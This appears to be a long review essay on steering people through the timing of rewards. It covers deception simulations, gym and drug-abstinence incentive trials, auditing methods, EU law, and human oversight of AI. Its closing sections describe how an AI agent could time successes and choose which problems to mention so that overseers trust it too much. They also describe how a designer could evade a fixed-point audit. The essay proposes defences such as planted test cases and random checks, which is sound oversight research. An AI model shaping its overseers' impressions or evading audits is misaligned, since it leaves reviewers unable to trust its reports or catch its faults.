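People can resist manipulation without understanding how it works. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) simulates players that do this in a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender offers the receiver a share of one unit, and both get nothing if the receiver rejects the offer.

The basic receiver believes that the sender either makes offers at random or has a limit on how much it will give up. Rejecting a low offer makes sense only against a sender with a limit, because that sender's next offer will be better. A more sophisticated sender can exploit this by opening with a fairly high offer, so that it looks random, and then offering very little, which the receiver keeps accepting.

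The receiver can't detect the trick from the probability of the offers alone, because a random sender choosing among 11 possible offers is exactly as likely to produce 0.1 twelve times in a row as any other particular sequence. It needs checks based on the sequence as a whole, and Alon, Barnby and colleagues added two. One measures how well a computer can compress the list of offers, since a repetitive list shrinks more than a random one should. The other compares the receiver's total with what it would expect to have earned by now.

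The check on earnings compares a sender's total with what a random sender would give. Over 12 rounds, a random sender offers 6 units on average (0.5 per round), with a standard deviation of about 1.1. A sender that opens with 0.4 and then offers 0.1 eleven times gives only 1.5 units, about four standard deviations below that average.

If the sender's behaviour fails these checks for every type of sender the receiver knows, the receiver rejects all offers for the rest of the game. This hurts both players, but the sender can predict it, so it varies its offers and pays more to avoid failing the checks. In the simulations, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. The defence reduces the deception but doesn't end it, because a sender that knows the checks can narrowly pass them.

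When its checks were set to be sensitive, the receiver also raised the alarm against senders that really were random, rejected their offers and earned less. No single setting worked best against every sender.

Too much suspicion can also make someone easier to exploit. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) simulated a receiver that could foresee a sender posing as random. The receiver did well against a deceptive sender and could bluff in return by pretending to be harder to please. But it needed five offers on average to recognise a truly random sender, while a simpler receiver needed two. It did worst against a simple sender that would have raised its offers after each rejection. It expected cunning opponents, mistook this sender for a random one and accepted its low offers. Because it never rejected them, it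 never learned that rejection would have brought higher offers, which is similar to how the hot stove effect traps learners.

Suspicion can also make honest signals useless. In *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, another simulation study by Alon and colleagues (2023), buyers learned to disguise what they wanted, and suspicious sellers learned to reinterpret or ignore what the buyers did. None of these three studies tested people, so they show what suspicion could do but not how common it is.

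### Would telling people change the bandit result?

Neither the Choice Engineering Competition nor the 2020 adversary experiment compared people who knew about the steering with people who didn't, so their results can't show whether disclosure would reduce the bias in an equal-budget bandit. There are reasonable arguments for either answer.

Wang and colleagues' experiment is a close parallel, but its result may not carry over to bandit tasks. Telling people that they were playing against a program made them cooperate more with extortion, perhaps because they no longer had a human rival to resent. Bandit players probably don't imagine a rival in the first place. Telling them that a program is designed to steer them toward one side could give them one, and some might avoid that side out of spite. Others might not care, since the two sides have equal budgets.

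The effect probably also depends on what people are told. The false-advice experiments suggest that people may trust a clear statement over their own results. That habit would protect a participant who reads that each side carries exactly 25 rewards. A participant who reads only that the program reacts to her clicks might test the other side more often, or she might search harder for a pattern, which RaCaS provides.

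An experiment could settle this by giving randomly assigned groups different information, running the same program on all of them, and comparing their bias and earnings. If scores varied as much as they did under RaCaS, about 180 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in bias.

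## How large and lasting are the effects outside the laboratory?

Paying people to exercise or to stay off drugs often works, at least while the payments last. But most studies of such payments can't show how much timing matters. Someone who earns $10 for going to the gym has a new reason to go, whatever pattern the payments follow. A field study helps answer this question only if it changes the timing or structure of the rewards while keeping their total value roughly the same.

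Few field studies pass that test, and the best ones also differ from the bandit task because their participants knew the payment schedule in advance, while bandit players had to infer what they could from their own results. These studies therefore measure how people respond to a payment schedule they can plan around, which isn't quite the same as influence through feedback.

### The same money, spread differently

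The cleanest comparison comes from Bachireddy, Joung and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Different Financial Incentive Structures on Promoting Physical Activity Among Adults*. They used an online platform that pays people for the steps their pedometers record, normally ten cents per 10,000 steps. For two weeks, they raised the average rate to $2 for three quarters of 3,515 users. For one group, the rate stayed at $2 throughout. For another, it started at 50 cents and rose by 50 cents every two days to $3.50. For a third, it fell from $3.50 to 50 cents. Someone who walked 7,000 steps every day would have earned $19.60 under any of the three schedules.

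The table shows how many more steps a day each group took than a control group on normal pay:

| Pay | During the two weeks | First week after | Second week after | Third week after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | +307 | +330 | +214 | −23 |
| Rising | +2 | −68 | −102 | −76 |
| Falling | +97 | +21 | −84 | +60 |

Constant pay raised daily steps by about 4%, and rising pay had no effect. By the second week after the payments ended, no group differed significantly from the control group.

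The constant group's result is less certain than the others. Its confidence interval is more than twice as wide even though the groups were the same size, so a few people with very large changes may have strongly affected the average.

The comparison between rising and falling pay is the most useful for the question of timing, because the two groups faced the same seven rates in opposite orders, much as a bandit designer can place the same 25 rewards early or late. People walked 95 more steps a day when the high rates came first. That is 1.4% of their daily steps, or about 0.03 standard deviations, compared with 1.16 for RaCaS. The two standardized figures aren't strictly comparable, because people's step counts differ for many reasons unrelated to pay. The 95-step difference is also uncertain, since it was no longer statistically significant when Bachireddy and colleagues left out days with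 implausibly low step counts.

In *The Structure of Health Incentives*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues also found that constant payments worked best. They offered employees of a large American company up to $160 over eight weeks for using the company gym. One group could earn $10 a visit throughout, for up to two visits a week. Another could earn $25 a visit for the first two weeks and $5 after that. The researchers thought that large early payments might help people who kept putting off joining.

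About 5% of non-members joined the gym without any payment, and each payment schedule raised that share by the same ten percentage points. Among existing members, $25 attracted only slightly more people than $10 did, and fewer came once the payment dropped to $5. If the first $10 produces most of the effect, a designer with a fixed budget should spread it evenly. This explanation doesn't involve learning from feedback, and it could also explain why constant pay did best in the step trial.

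A third schedule comes closer to the intermittent rewards of the laboratory. Carrera and colleagues paid some existing members $10 a visit in eight weeks chosen at random from 16, and told them each week whether they would be paid for visits the next week. If the payments had worked only in paid weeks, the average effect over the 16 weeks would have been half that of constant pay. The actual effect was between 60% and 100% of that of constant pay, so people kept some of their new habit through the unpaid weeks. But over 24 weeks the schedule's lead over constant pay was small and not statistically significant.

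In the eight weeks after constant payments stopped, people kept about half of the increase in their visits, but a few months later they were going about as often as the control group. The schedule with large early payments left no measurable increase once it ended. Larger sums don't necessarily help either. In *Can Financial Incentives Help People Trying to Establish New Habits?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2018) offered new gym members $30 or $60. The payments had a moderate effect on visits in the first six weeks and none after that.

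### Nine cents for coming back

The largest field test of reward structure is a 2021 megastudy led by Katy Milkman of the Wharton School. A megastudy is a massive field experiment that tests many treatments at once on the same measured outcome (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022, *A guide to megastudies*). This one assigned 61,293 members of the gym chain 24 Hour Fitness to one of 53 four-week programmes or a control group.

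The basic programme helped people plan their workouts, texted them a reminder 30 minutes before each one, and paid about 22 cents in Amazon points per visit. According to Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, the most successful programme added a nine-cent bonus for coming to the next planned workout after missing one. People in that group visited the gym 27% more often than the control group.

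This programme is a simple adaptive schedule that resembles the 2020 bandit adversary's tactic of briefly rewarding the target more often after the simulated player strayed from it. People couldn't profit by missing workouts on purpose, because one missed visit and one return paid 31 cents, while two visits paid 44 cents.

Much of the 27% came from the plans, texts and basic payments. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *A penny for your squats* puts the gain over the basic programme at about 16%. The control group averaged 1.48 visits a week, so the bonus itself added about a quarter of a visit a week, or one visit over the programme.

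That is still a large effect for a nine-cent bonus. Another programme paid $1.75 a visit and raised visits by 14% over the basic programme. At those attendance rates, it would have cost about $13 per person over the four weeks, compared with less than $2 for the programme with the return bonus. So a small, well-timed reward seems to have raised visits as much as a far larger one paid for every visit.

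But the megastudy didn't hold the total value of rewards constant. *Huge New Study Identifies Dozens of Ways to Boost Exercise* (Kish, 2021) reports that incentives ranged from $0.11 to $1.79 across programmes. Nine cents is also so little that the bonus may have worked mainly as a message that one missed workout needn't lead to another. Separating the effect of the message from that of the money would require a group that got the same message without the nine cents.

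The ranking is also unreliable. Collins (2024), in *What we learn when we test everything*, points out that the winner's effect was statistically indistinguishable from those of about half the other programmes. *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling* (2026), which reuses the data, lists effects of 0.403 extra visits a week for the return bonus and 0.365 for the higher pay. The difference of 0.038 is smaller than its standard error, which works out at about 0.042.

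Duckworth and Milkman warn that their estimate of the top programme's effect is probably too high, a problem known as the winner's curse. With about 1,000 people in a programme, chance typically moves its average by around 0.036 visits a week. If all 53 programmes had been equally good, chance alone would have made the top one look better than the rest by about 0.08 visits a week.

Few of the effects lasted after the rewards ended. During the four weeks, 45% of the programmes significantly increased visits. Afterwards, only 8% had a measurable effect, according to a press release from Nature Asia. That is about four of the 53 programmes, and chance alone would produce two or three at the usual 5% threshold.

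Experts didn't foresee which programmes would work. The researchers surveyed more than 300 of them, according to Ventura Breeze's *Physical activity*, and Collins reports that their forecasts were too high and unrelated to the results. A designer relying on expert intuition would have done no better than one picking a programme at random, at least at this gym chain.

### Rewards for staying off drugs

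Contingency management is a treatment that rewards patients for meeting a goal that staff can check, usually a negative drug test. It offers some of the strongest evidence that rewards can change behaviour when the stakes are high. *Contingency Management for Patients Receiving Medication for Opioid Use Disorder* pools trials and finds effects of 0.70 standard deviations on abstinence from stimulants and 0.58 on abstinence from illicit opioids. These figures compare patients who got rewards with patients who didn't, so they can't show how much the reward schedule matters.

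A trial with smokers comes closer. *The effects of fixed versus escalating reinforcement schedules on smoking abstinence* (2015) describes 146 people in a 12-week programme that tested their breath for carbon monoxide. One group earned $19.75 for every clean sample. Another earned $5 for the first clean sample, and the payment rose by 50 cents with each consecutive one. Both schedules pay $1,185 for 60 clean samples in a row. Similar proportions of the two groups gave at least one clean sample, but the group with escalating pay stayed abstinent longer.

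They did so although the escalating schedule paid less for most of its length. Twenty clean samples in a row earned $195 under the escalating schedule and $395 under the fixed one.

Escalating pay also makes a lapse far more expensive. Suppose a lapse resets the pay to $5, as is common in these programmes, and a smoker lapses once after 30 clean samples, then stays abstinent for the remaining 29. The lapse costs her about $470 under the escalating schedule and $19.75 under the fixed one. The schedules therefore differ in the penalty for a lapse, even if their maximum value is the same. The trial is good evidence that the structure of rewards matters, but much weaker evidence that their timing alone does.

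This also helps explain why rising pay worked so well for smokers and so badly for walkers. The rate for steps rose over time whatever people did, while the rate for smokers rose only with an unbroken record, so each success gave them more to lose. In *Contingency management*, Roll and Shoptaw report a pilot study in which people dependent on methamphetamine also did best when rewards grew with consecutive clean tests and reset after a positive one. But *Effects of escalating and descending schedules of incentives on cigarette smoking* notes that descending payments can increase abstinence from cocaine, so escalation isn't essential.

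Other clinics let patients draw prizes. *Contingency Management for Dually Diagnosed Inpatients with Psychosis* describes a bowl of 500 slips:

| Slips | What each is worth |
|---|---|
| 250 | A message such as "good job" |
| 174 | €2 |
| 50 | €5 |
| 25 | €20 |
| 1 | €100 |

A patient draws one slip from a bowl after the first clean urine sample, two after the second and so on up to eight, and starts again at one after a positive sample. The average slip is worth about €2.40, so eight clean samples in a row earn 36 draws worth about €86. Half the draws pay nothing, so the rewards follow a kind of variable schedule, which patients might find more exciting than a fixed payment.

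The trials of prize draws described here can't show whether that excitement helps. In a methamphetamine trial by Roll, Petry and colleagues, patients who drew prizes on top of their usual treatment were abstinent for five weeks, compared with three for those who got only the usual treatment. To isolate the effect of the draws, researchers would have to compare them with fixed payments that have the same average value and escalate and reset in the same way.

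Some clinics use adaptive schedules that reward a smoker for progressively lower carbon monoxide readings. *The effects of percentile versus fixed criterion schedules on smoking* reports that these schedules lead to longer abstinence than paying only for full abstinence. But smokers on the adaptive schedule typically earn more for their first abstinent sample, so the advantage could come from the larger payment.

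Contingency management may have more lasting effects than payments for exercise. *Effectiveness and safety of psychosocial interventions* compares rewarding patients in treatment for cannabis use for abstinence with rewarding them for attending sessions, both on top of talking therapy. Patients rewarded for abstinence may keep their advantage over those rewarded for attendance for six months or more after treatment, though only a few studies followed them that long. Both groups got rewards, so what the rewards were for probably mattered. The comparison doesn't show whether a different schedule of rewards for the same goal would have lasting effects.

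### Likes as rewards

Social media has many features of a bandit task. People post repeatedly, the feedback varies, and a platform has some control over who sees a post and when its author hears about the response. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, used more than a million posts to test whether people learn from likes the way reward-learning models predict.

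Their model concerns how long people wait between posts. Posting takes effort, but waiting means missing the likes that another post would bring. A simple way to write this trade-off is to suppose that a wait of τ days costs

C/τ + Rτ

where C reflects the effort of posting and R is the number of likes a person expects to gain per day. The cost is lowest when τ = √(C/R), so someone who comes to expect four times as many likes should wait half as long. People have to estimate R from experience, which gives a platform some room to influence them through feedback. Lindström and colleagues found that people spaced their posts roughly as such a model predicts, and an online experiment with 176 participants confirmed that social rewards can change how people post.

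But these results are about the amount of reward. A person who gets more likes has a better reason to post, just as a gym member who is paid more has a better reason to go. Under the model, the order of likes could also matter while someone is still learning what to expect, since a burst of early likes would raise her estimate of R. Lindström and colleagues didn't measure how large that effect would be if the total number of likes stayed the same.

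A platform could measure the effect of the timing of likes by randomly assigning users to receive them either as they arrive or in batches, without adding or removing any. People waiting for a batch might open the app more often to check, so the researchers would need to measure posting and checking separately.

### Near misses and slot machines

A slot machine can make a loss look close to a win without changing what the player wins. In a near miss, two jackpot symbols line up and the third stops just above or below the line. *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses* explains that machines often produce near misses with virtual reels, software that makes the symbols next to a jackpot symbol appear more often. Skinner noted that a near miss "costs the owner of the device nothing" and thought it would encourage people to keep playing.

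The near miss is a fair test of feedback at constant value, although it changes how outcomes look, not when rewards arrive. In *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines*, Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2019) tested whether near misses keep players going after the wins stop. They compared near misses with losing patterns that looked less like a win, first in pigeons and then in people. Near misses didn't make pigeons or people persist longer.

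Other studies still report an effect of near misses. *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette* cites research in which people played longer when near misses came on 30% of spins than when they came on 15% or 45%. The proposed explanation is that rarer near misses don't reliably predict a win, while more frequent ones come too often without a win to stay rewarding. A careful experiment could easily miss an effect confined to a narrow range of frequencies. Researchers who try several frequencies could also easily find such an effect by chance, so a replication that fixed the frequencies beforehand would be more convincing.

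People may like near misses even if near misses don't make them persist. *Macphail (1987) Revisited* reports that when two machines offer the same chance of winning, people prefer the one with more near misses, while pigeons tend to avoid it. A bandit designer wants to influence which option people choose, so this preference is closer to the designer's goal than persistence is. A casino might also care which of two machines a customer chooses.

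The near-miss experiments don't estimate the effect of how often a machine pays. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning players to one of two machines that each cost $1 a spin and return 90 cents on average, one by paying $9 on one spin in ten and the other by paying $90 on one spin in a hundred. If players spent longer on the first, the frequency of wins would be a likely reason, though some people might prefer smaller prizes. Records from real casinos would be hard to interpret, because players choose their own machines.

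### Would the bandit effect shrink or grow?

A bandit player has to click one side or the other, but outside the laboratory people can also do nothing. In the company gym trial, about 85% of non-members never joined, although they could have earned up to $160. Someone who ignores a programme never receives most of its rewards, so the timing of those rewards can hardly influence her.

The choices are also harder than a click in the bandit task. A gym visit takes most of an hour, and a smoker who abstains has to endure withdrawal. People usually have strong reasons for such choices, so the order of rewards is less likely to decide them.

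Feedback was slower too. In the step trial, people got an email each Sunday with their weekly earnings. Steps rose around the time of the first email, possibly because people responded to seeing their earnings. But the researchers also sent everyone a reminder to be active that day.

However, nobody tuned the field schedules as the competition's entrants and the 2020 team tuned theirs. Constant, rising and falling pay are about the simplest designs possible, and in the bandit simulations an optimised list had a much larger effect than the simplest one. The field trials therefore can't set an upper limit on the effect a skilled designer could have.

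A designer outside the laboratory may also have much more time and data. Someone who opens an app 50 times a day makes 350 choices in a week, more than in three bandit sessions. A company can fit a learner model to that person, try thousands of schedules on other users, and keep adjusting for years. But longer exposure could weaken the influence, as it did in the simulated-driving experiment.

The laboratory results seem most likely to carry over to choices that take little effort, come up often and have options of nearly equal value, such as which of two similar videos to watch next. A person making such a choice has little reason to resist and gets feedback almost immediately. The exercise and drug trials involve the opposite kind of choice, so their small or short-lived effects are weak evidence of how far an app could steer its users. The social-media and gambling studies are closer,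 but they don't measure the effect of timing with total reward held constant. The size and duration of the effect on everyday choices therefore remain unknown.

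## What do these limits imply for oversight?

An auditor may need to know now whether a system is steering its users through the timing of their rewards, even though field studies haven't settled how far an app can steer everyday choices. People who supervise AI have a related problem, because they learn how far to trust a system from a series of successes and failures that the system helps to produce. There is little direct evidence for either job, so much of the practical advice has to be inferred.

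### Where a preference comes to rest

*Attractor Inversion*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, is the most direct attempt so far to detect this kind of steering. The researchers fitted recurrent networks with four memory units to people's choices in the bandit task and in the go/no-go task, where an adversary controls only the order of events. Because the networks were so small, the researchers could work out their fixed points, the states where a network's memory settles if the same event keeps happening.

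A one-number memory shows the idea. Let L be the log-odds of choosing a particular option, so that zero means 50% and a positive number means more than 50%. Suppose every unrewarded click changes it like this:

L ← 0.8L + 0.222

L rises from zero to 0.22, 0.40 and 0.54, then more slowly until it levels off at 1.11, the preference this person would end up with after a long run of misses.

In the bandit task, the fixed point for unrewarded clicks on one of the options was −0.24 (a probability of 44%) in ordinary sessions and +1.11 (75%) under the adversary. According to a second abstract of *Attractor Inversion*, only the fixed points for unrewarded clicks moved significantly. This is consistent with the adversary working mainly by changing what people do after an unrewarded click, which is the usual outcome when each option is rewarded on a quarter of trials. The change after rewarded clicks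 wasn't significant (p = 0.396), but that doesn't rule out an effect.

Fixed points can exaggerate how much behaviour changed. In the go/no-go task, the fixed point for no-go trials moved from −2.81 to +1.32, or from 6% to 79% as probabilities. In Dezfouli and colleagues' version of that task, the adversary raised the actual error rate on no-go trials only from 27% to 33%. A fixed point is the value the model would approach over an endless run of identical trials, which no participant experienced.

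### Can the method predict who is susceptible?

The researchers also report that a person's baseline fixed point predicts susceptibility, with a correlation of −0.60. The slope was −0.86, meaning that a person whose baseline was one unit higher shifted 0.86 units less. They classed 36% of people as resistant, and these people had started out close to indifferent between the options. If this holds up, an auditor could identify vulnerable users before any steering begins. (So could a designer looking for people to steer.)

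A correlation of −0.60 is less impressive than it looks if susceptibility means the change from baseline, as the units of the slope suggest, because the baseline is then part of both quantities being correlated. If steering gave everyone a new fixed point unrelated to the old one, people who started low would still rise more on average than people who started high. The slope would be exactly −1 and, if the spread stayed the same, the correlation would be −0.71. The reported figures aren't far from those, and they imply a correlation of only about 0.12 between where people started and where they finished.

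Predicting how an individual will respond to steering also requires data on that person before and during it. Dezfouli and colleagues ran their bandit adversary on new people, so their experiment lacks this data. A convincing test would measure people in an ordinary session, predict how often each would choose the target under an adversary, and then run the adversary on them.

### Is the audit deployable?

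In the proposed audit, an auditor fits a small network to each user's log of choices and rewards, extracts the fixed point for unrewarded clicks on one option, and flags users whose fixed point drifts outside the range found in unsteered people. The results support the claim that steering leaves a trace in groups of people playing simple laboratory tasks, which is narrower than the researchers' claim that the audit is the first "deployable auditing framework" for this purpose.

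One difficulty is that a bandit session seems to provide too few trials to fit a network to one person, as the earlier work on tiny networks suggests. Heavy users of an app would easily produce enough clicks, but they would be choosing among thousands of changing items rather than between two fixed options.

The range for unsteered people is harder to measure, because a platform that personalises everyone's feed may have no unsteered people. Fixed points would also drift for users who change for innocent reasons, such as discovering that they like one kind of video.

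Audits of individual users can also produce many false alarms. Suppose a designer is steering 10,000 of a platform's million users, and the auditor flags anyone outside the range that holds 95% of unsteered users. If the test catches 60% of the steered users, it flags 6,000 of them along with 49,500 who were not steered, so only about one flag in nine would be right. The 60% is invented. A real audit would need a measured figure, which a significant difference between groups doesn't provide.

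The second abstract also suggests that drift in the fixed points could reveal steering "before behavioral effects become observable". The network is trained only on behaviour, so it can't detect an effect that isn't present in behaviour. It might detect a change in how someone responds to misses before her overall bias moves, which would still be useful. A designer who knew about the audit could try to evade it by training an adversary that is penalised when the fixed point drifts too far, much as the deceptive senders in the ultimatum simulations learned to narrowly pass the receiver's checks.

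### How many people would an auditor need?

The simplest alternative is to count how often people choose the target, though one person's count is weak evidence. In the RaCaS results of Shani-Narkiss and colleagues, the standard deviation between people was about 17 percentage points. If unsteered people vary as much around 50%, about one in eight of them would choose the target at least 70% of the time.

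A log in which a person chose one option 70 times out of 100 shows only that she had a preference. An auditor could easily mistake it for proof that a designer steered her, because a fair coin would land heads 70 times in fewer than one in 10,000 sets of 100 flips. Under the same assumptions, a log showing exactly 70% only doubles the odds that she was steered. If 1% of users are steered, her chance of being one of them rises to about 2%.

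A longer log wouldn't help much either. If clicks were independent, chance would contribute a standard deviation of only about five points over 100 clicks, so most of the 17-point spread would come from real differences between people. With 10,000 clicks per person, the spread would still be about 16 points.

Averaging over people does help. The number needed is roughly

n = (2.8 × spread / shift)²

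where 2.8 combines the usual 5% threshold for significance (1.96) with an 80% chance of detecting a real shift (0.84). If an auditor knows that the average would be 50% without steering, a 20-point shift takes (2.8 × 17 / 20)² = 5.7, or six people. An auditor who has to compare steered users with a separate unsteered group needs twice as many in each group:

| Shift in average bias | People needed with a known 50% baseline | People needed in each of two groups |
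|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 6 | 12 |
| 5 points | 90 | 180 |
| 2 points | 570 | 1,100 |
| 1 point | 2,300 | 4,500 |

The smallest numbers are slightly too low for an auditor who has to estimate the spread from the same few people. That auditor would need about eight people to detect the 20-point shift.

These numbers are tiny for a large platform. With a million users and a known baseline, an auditor could detect a shift of a twentieth of a point. But outside a laboratory, nobody knows the baseline, which is how often people would have picked one video over another anyway. The cleanest way to measure it is to randomly assign some users to a version whose rewards don't respond to their behaviour. Normally only the company can do that, so an outside auditor would need its cooperation or a legal power to demand the test.

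### Why a record of the rewards is stronger evidence

People's choices show only how they responded, so overseers who want to see what the designer did need a record of the reward every option would have given, including the options people didn't choose.

Suppose a program puts none of the other side's 25 rewards in the first 25 trials. If it had placed them at random over the session, this would happen in about one session in 4,600. An auditor with the full record of a single session could therefore be confident that the rewards hadn't fallen that way by chance. Now suppose the auditor can see only what the player saw, and the player clicked the other side eight times in those trials and missed each time. With random placement, all eight clicks would miss in about 9% of sessions, so the auditor couldn't conclude much.

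Not every test is this sharp, even with the full record. For example, an auditor could check whether the other side carries fewer rewards when people click it than when they don't. Under RaCaS, the published averages imply that it carries a reward on about 21% of the trials where people click it and 27% of those where they don't. That difference is well within chance for one session, and an auditor would need about 23 sessions to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The test still has a big advantage over counting clicks, because the auditor doesn't need to know what people would have chosen without steering. If rewards fall at random, the two rates should be about equal whether a person loves black or hardly ever clicks it.

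An auditor with access to the program itself could also feed it invented histories. If two histories differ by one click and the program then places the rewards differently, with the same random numbers in both runs, it is responding to people's choices. That alone doesn't prove harm, since the manager that made groups of players richer also responded to their choices. But the auditor can use this test to find programs that deserve a closer look, without steering anyone.

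This kind of audit is easier in a bandit task than on a platform. A bandit designer sets the rewards for both options before each click, but a video feed has no fixed reward for a video that nobody opened. The closest equivalents are the feed's candidate items, their scores, and the rules for when it releases likes and notifications. An auditor would also need some assurance that the company hadn't edited the record. For example, the company could file the planned outcomes with a third party before people choose.

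### What European law covers

The EU's AI Act bans some manipulative uses of AI. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI that subtly manipulates people without their noticing, even when nobody intended the manipulation, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. This matters for trained adversaries because a company could train a program to get more clicks without intending the tactics it finds. Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and regulators must assess each case individually, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

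The European Commission published non-binding guidelines on the bans two days after the bans took effect. One of the guidelines' examples of exploiting a vulnerability is AI that creates "personalised and unpredictable rewards through addictive reinforcement schedules" to encourage excessive play. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* quotes this passage and explains that "lawful persuasion" is still allowed. A system is likely to count as lawful persuasion if it operates transparently, facilitates free and informed consent, and follows other relevant laws. Wiggin, a law firm, adds that the bans are meant to cover only exploitation likely to cause serious harm.

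A program like RaCaS would probably not meet this legal test. It doesn't operate transparently, but choosing the wrong side of a screen for pennies isn't a serious harm. Its rules were also written by hand, so it might not count as an AI system. The size of the bias isn't the deciding factor, so a two-point shift in how often vulnerable people gamble could matter more in law than a 20-point shift in choices between black and white.

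In February 2026 the Commission also reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's design breaks the Digital Services Act, the EU's rulebook for online platforms. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, reports that one of its concerns was that infinite scroll "rewards" users with new content and could push them into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and promised to challenge them. In July the Commission made similar preliminary findings against Facebook and Instagram. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU*, reports that Meta faces fines of up to $12 billion if it doesn't disable autoplay and infinite scroll.

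New legislation may go further. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), two recent European Commission proposals, the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The Commission published the *Digital Fairness Act* on 11 November 2026, and its explanatory memorandum lists addictive design alongside dark patterns, which are interfaces that trick or pressure people into choices.

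Article 10 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would forbid any trader from running an online interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The Digital Services Act has a similar rule, but it covers only online platforms (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). Fines could reach 6% of worldwide turnover. People could also switch off features that were designed to encourage compulsive use, or that the company could reasonably have foreseen would encourage it (Stanciuc, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The proposal isn't law yet, and neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents national governments, has taken a position.

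Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". This definition would matter a lot for reward schedules, because consumer law could then apply to a designer who only wants people to keep scrolling and never sells them anything.

But another of its remedies, requiring games to disclose the odds of paid loot boxes (bundles of virtual items with random contents), might not reveal how rewards are timed. In the bandit task, a designer could truthfully announce that each side has a reward on 25% of trials and still place one side's rewards on trials when people are unlikely to choose it. A stronger disclosure would state whether the odds on a draw depend on what the player has done before.

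New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's SB 976, both from 2024, restrict "addictive feeds" for minors unless a parent consents. Both laws define such feeds largely by their use of data about the user to select content. That definition would cover much personalised steering but not a static list that steers people in general.

### How supervisors learn to trust

Supervising an AI system can resemble a bandit task with very poor feedback. For example, an engineer reviewing an AI agent's code can accept each piece or check it closely. If she accepts a piece, she learns of a fault only if something later breaks. Checking takes half an hour and usually finds nothing, so a Q-learner in her position would soon stop doing it. If one piece in 100 has a serious fault, she has a 61% chance of finding none in the first 50, even if she checks every piece perfectly.

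The AI can influence what its overseer sees by deciding when to call a task finished, how to describe the result and which problems to mention. If its training rewards the overseer's approval, its score resembles that of the bandit adversary. No experiment has shown that systems trained this way learn to time their successes, but learning to do so wouldn't require intent.

People adjust their trust to the outcomes they see. Reviewing earlier research, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025) report in *Position* that trust rises with a system's accuracy and that a few conspicuous errors can make people hesitate to use it again. Bad experiences seem to weigh more than good ones. *Position* also warns that people check a system less carefully if it gets the first few tasks right, so they can miss a serious error later. The paper's own simulations suggest that the damage from an attack depends partly on its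 timing.

People can react harshly when they see an algorithm make errors. In an experiment by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who hadn't, even when they had seen it outperform a human.

Together, these findings suggest that trust depends on the errors people notice, which may be very different from the errors a system makes. People may trust a system too little if its mistakes are frequent but obvious, and far too much if they are rare but well hidden. Lasting first impressions, like those in the two-button experiment, could make this worse, though it isn't clear that professional reviewers with more at stake would react the same way.

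How much people rely on AI also depends on the circumstances. Fan and colleagues cite research in which people under time pressure tended to follow the AI, while people confident in their own judgement deferred to it less. Studies disagree about how task difficulty affects trust. Some found more trust on easy tasks, others more on hard ones, and several found the least on tasks of medium difficulty.

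### Why people miss rare faults

People who rarely find a fault become worse at noticing one. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search cluttered images for a target, somewhat as airport staff search luggage for weapons. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in 10 did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

Part of the problem may be that people say "nothing there" too quickly and realise their mistake a moment later. When Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their previous answer, the extra misses largely disappeared. In later experiments, though, people who could correct themselves still missed some kinds of rare target. So an undo button is worth having, but it can't replace other precautions.

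Reliable automation causes a similar lapse. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people fly a simulated aircraft while an automatic system checked for malfunctions. People were much worse at noticing the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it switched between high and low every ten minutes. They did well in both conditions when monitoring was their only task, so a supervisor with other work is probably more likely to miss failures.

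None of these experiments involved people reviewing the work of a modern AI agent. Reading code or a long report takes far more reasoning than searching an image, and a fault in it may have no recognizable appearance. Miss rates could easily be higher in such reviews.

### Safeguards

Every successful tactic in the bandit task depended on control over when outcomes appeared. Supervisors can take back some of that control with test cases, which contain deliberately planted faults and appear on a schedule the AI neither sets nor knows. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) provide the best evidence for this. They found that several other attempts to reduce misses of rare targets failed, but short practice periods with many targets and full feedback helped people stay alert when targets became rare again.

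Test cases take time to review. If ten pieces of work in 1,000 have real faults, raising the share of faulty work to a tenth means adding 100 faulty test cases. Based on the image-search figures, the reviewer would then miss about 1.6 of the ten real faults instead of three. Because so much extra checking would catch only between one and two more faults, it makes sense mainly where a fault would do serious harm. Short practice periods would take less time.

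A supervisor who checks only what looks suspicious relies on appearances that the AI can influence. Checking accepted work at random avoids this weakness and gives a fair estimate of the fault rate, whatever the AI does about timing or presentation. With 50 random checks a week and a fault rate of 1%, she has a 95% chance of selecting at least one fault within six weeks. If she misses 30% of the faults she looks at, her chance of finding one in that time falls to 88%. Rangi and colleagues' proof about checking rewards offers encouraging theoretical support, but it concerns an algorithm that always recognises the truth when it checks, so it doesn't show how many checks a person needs.

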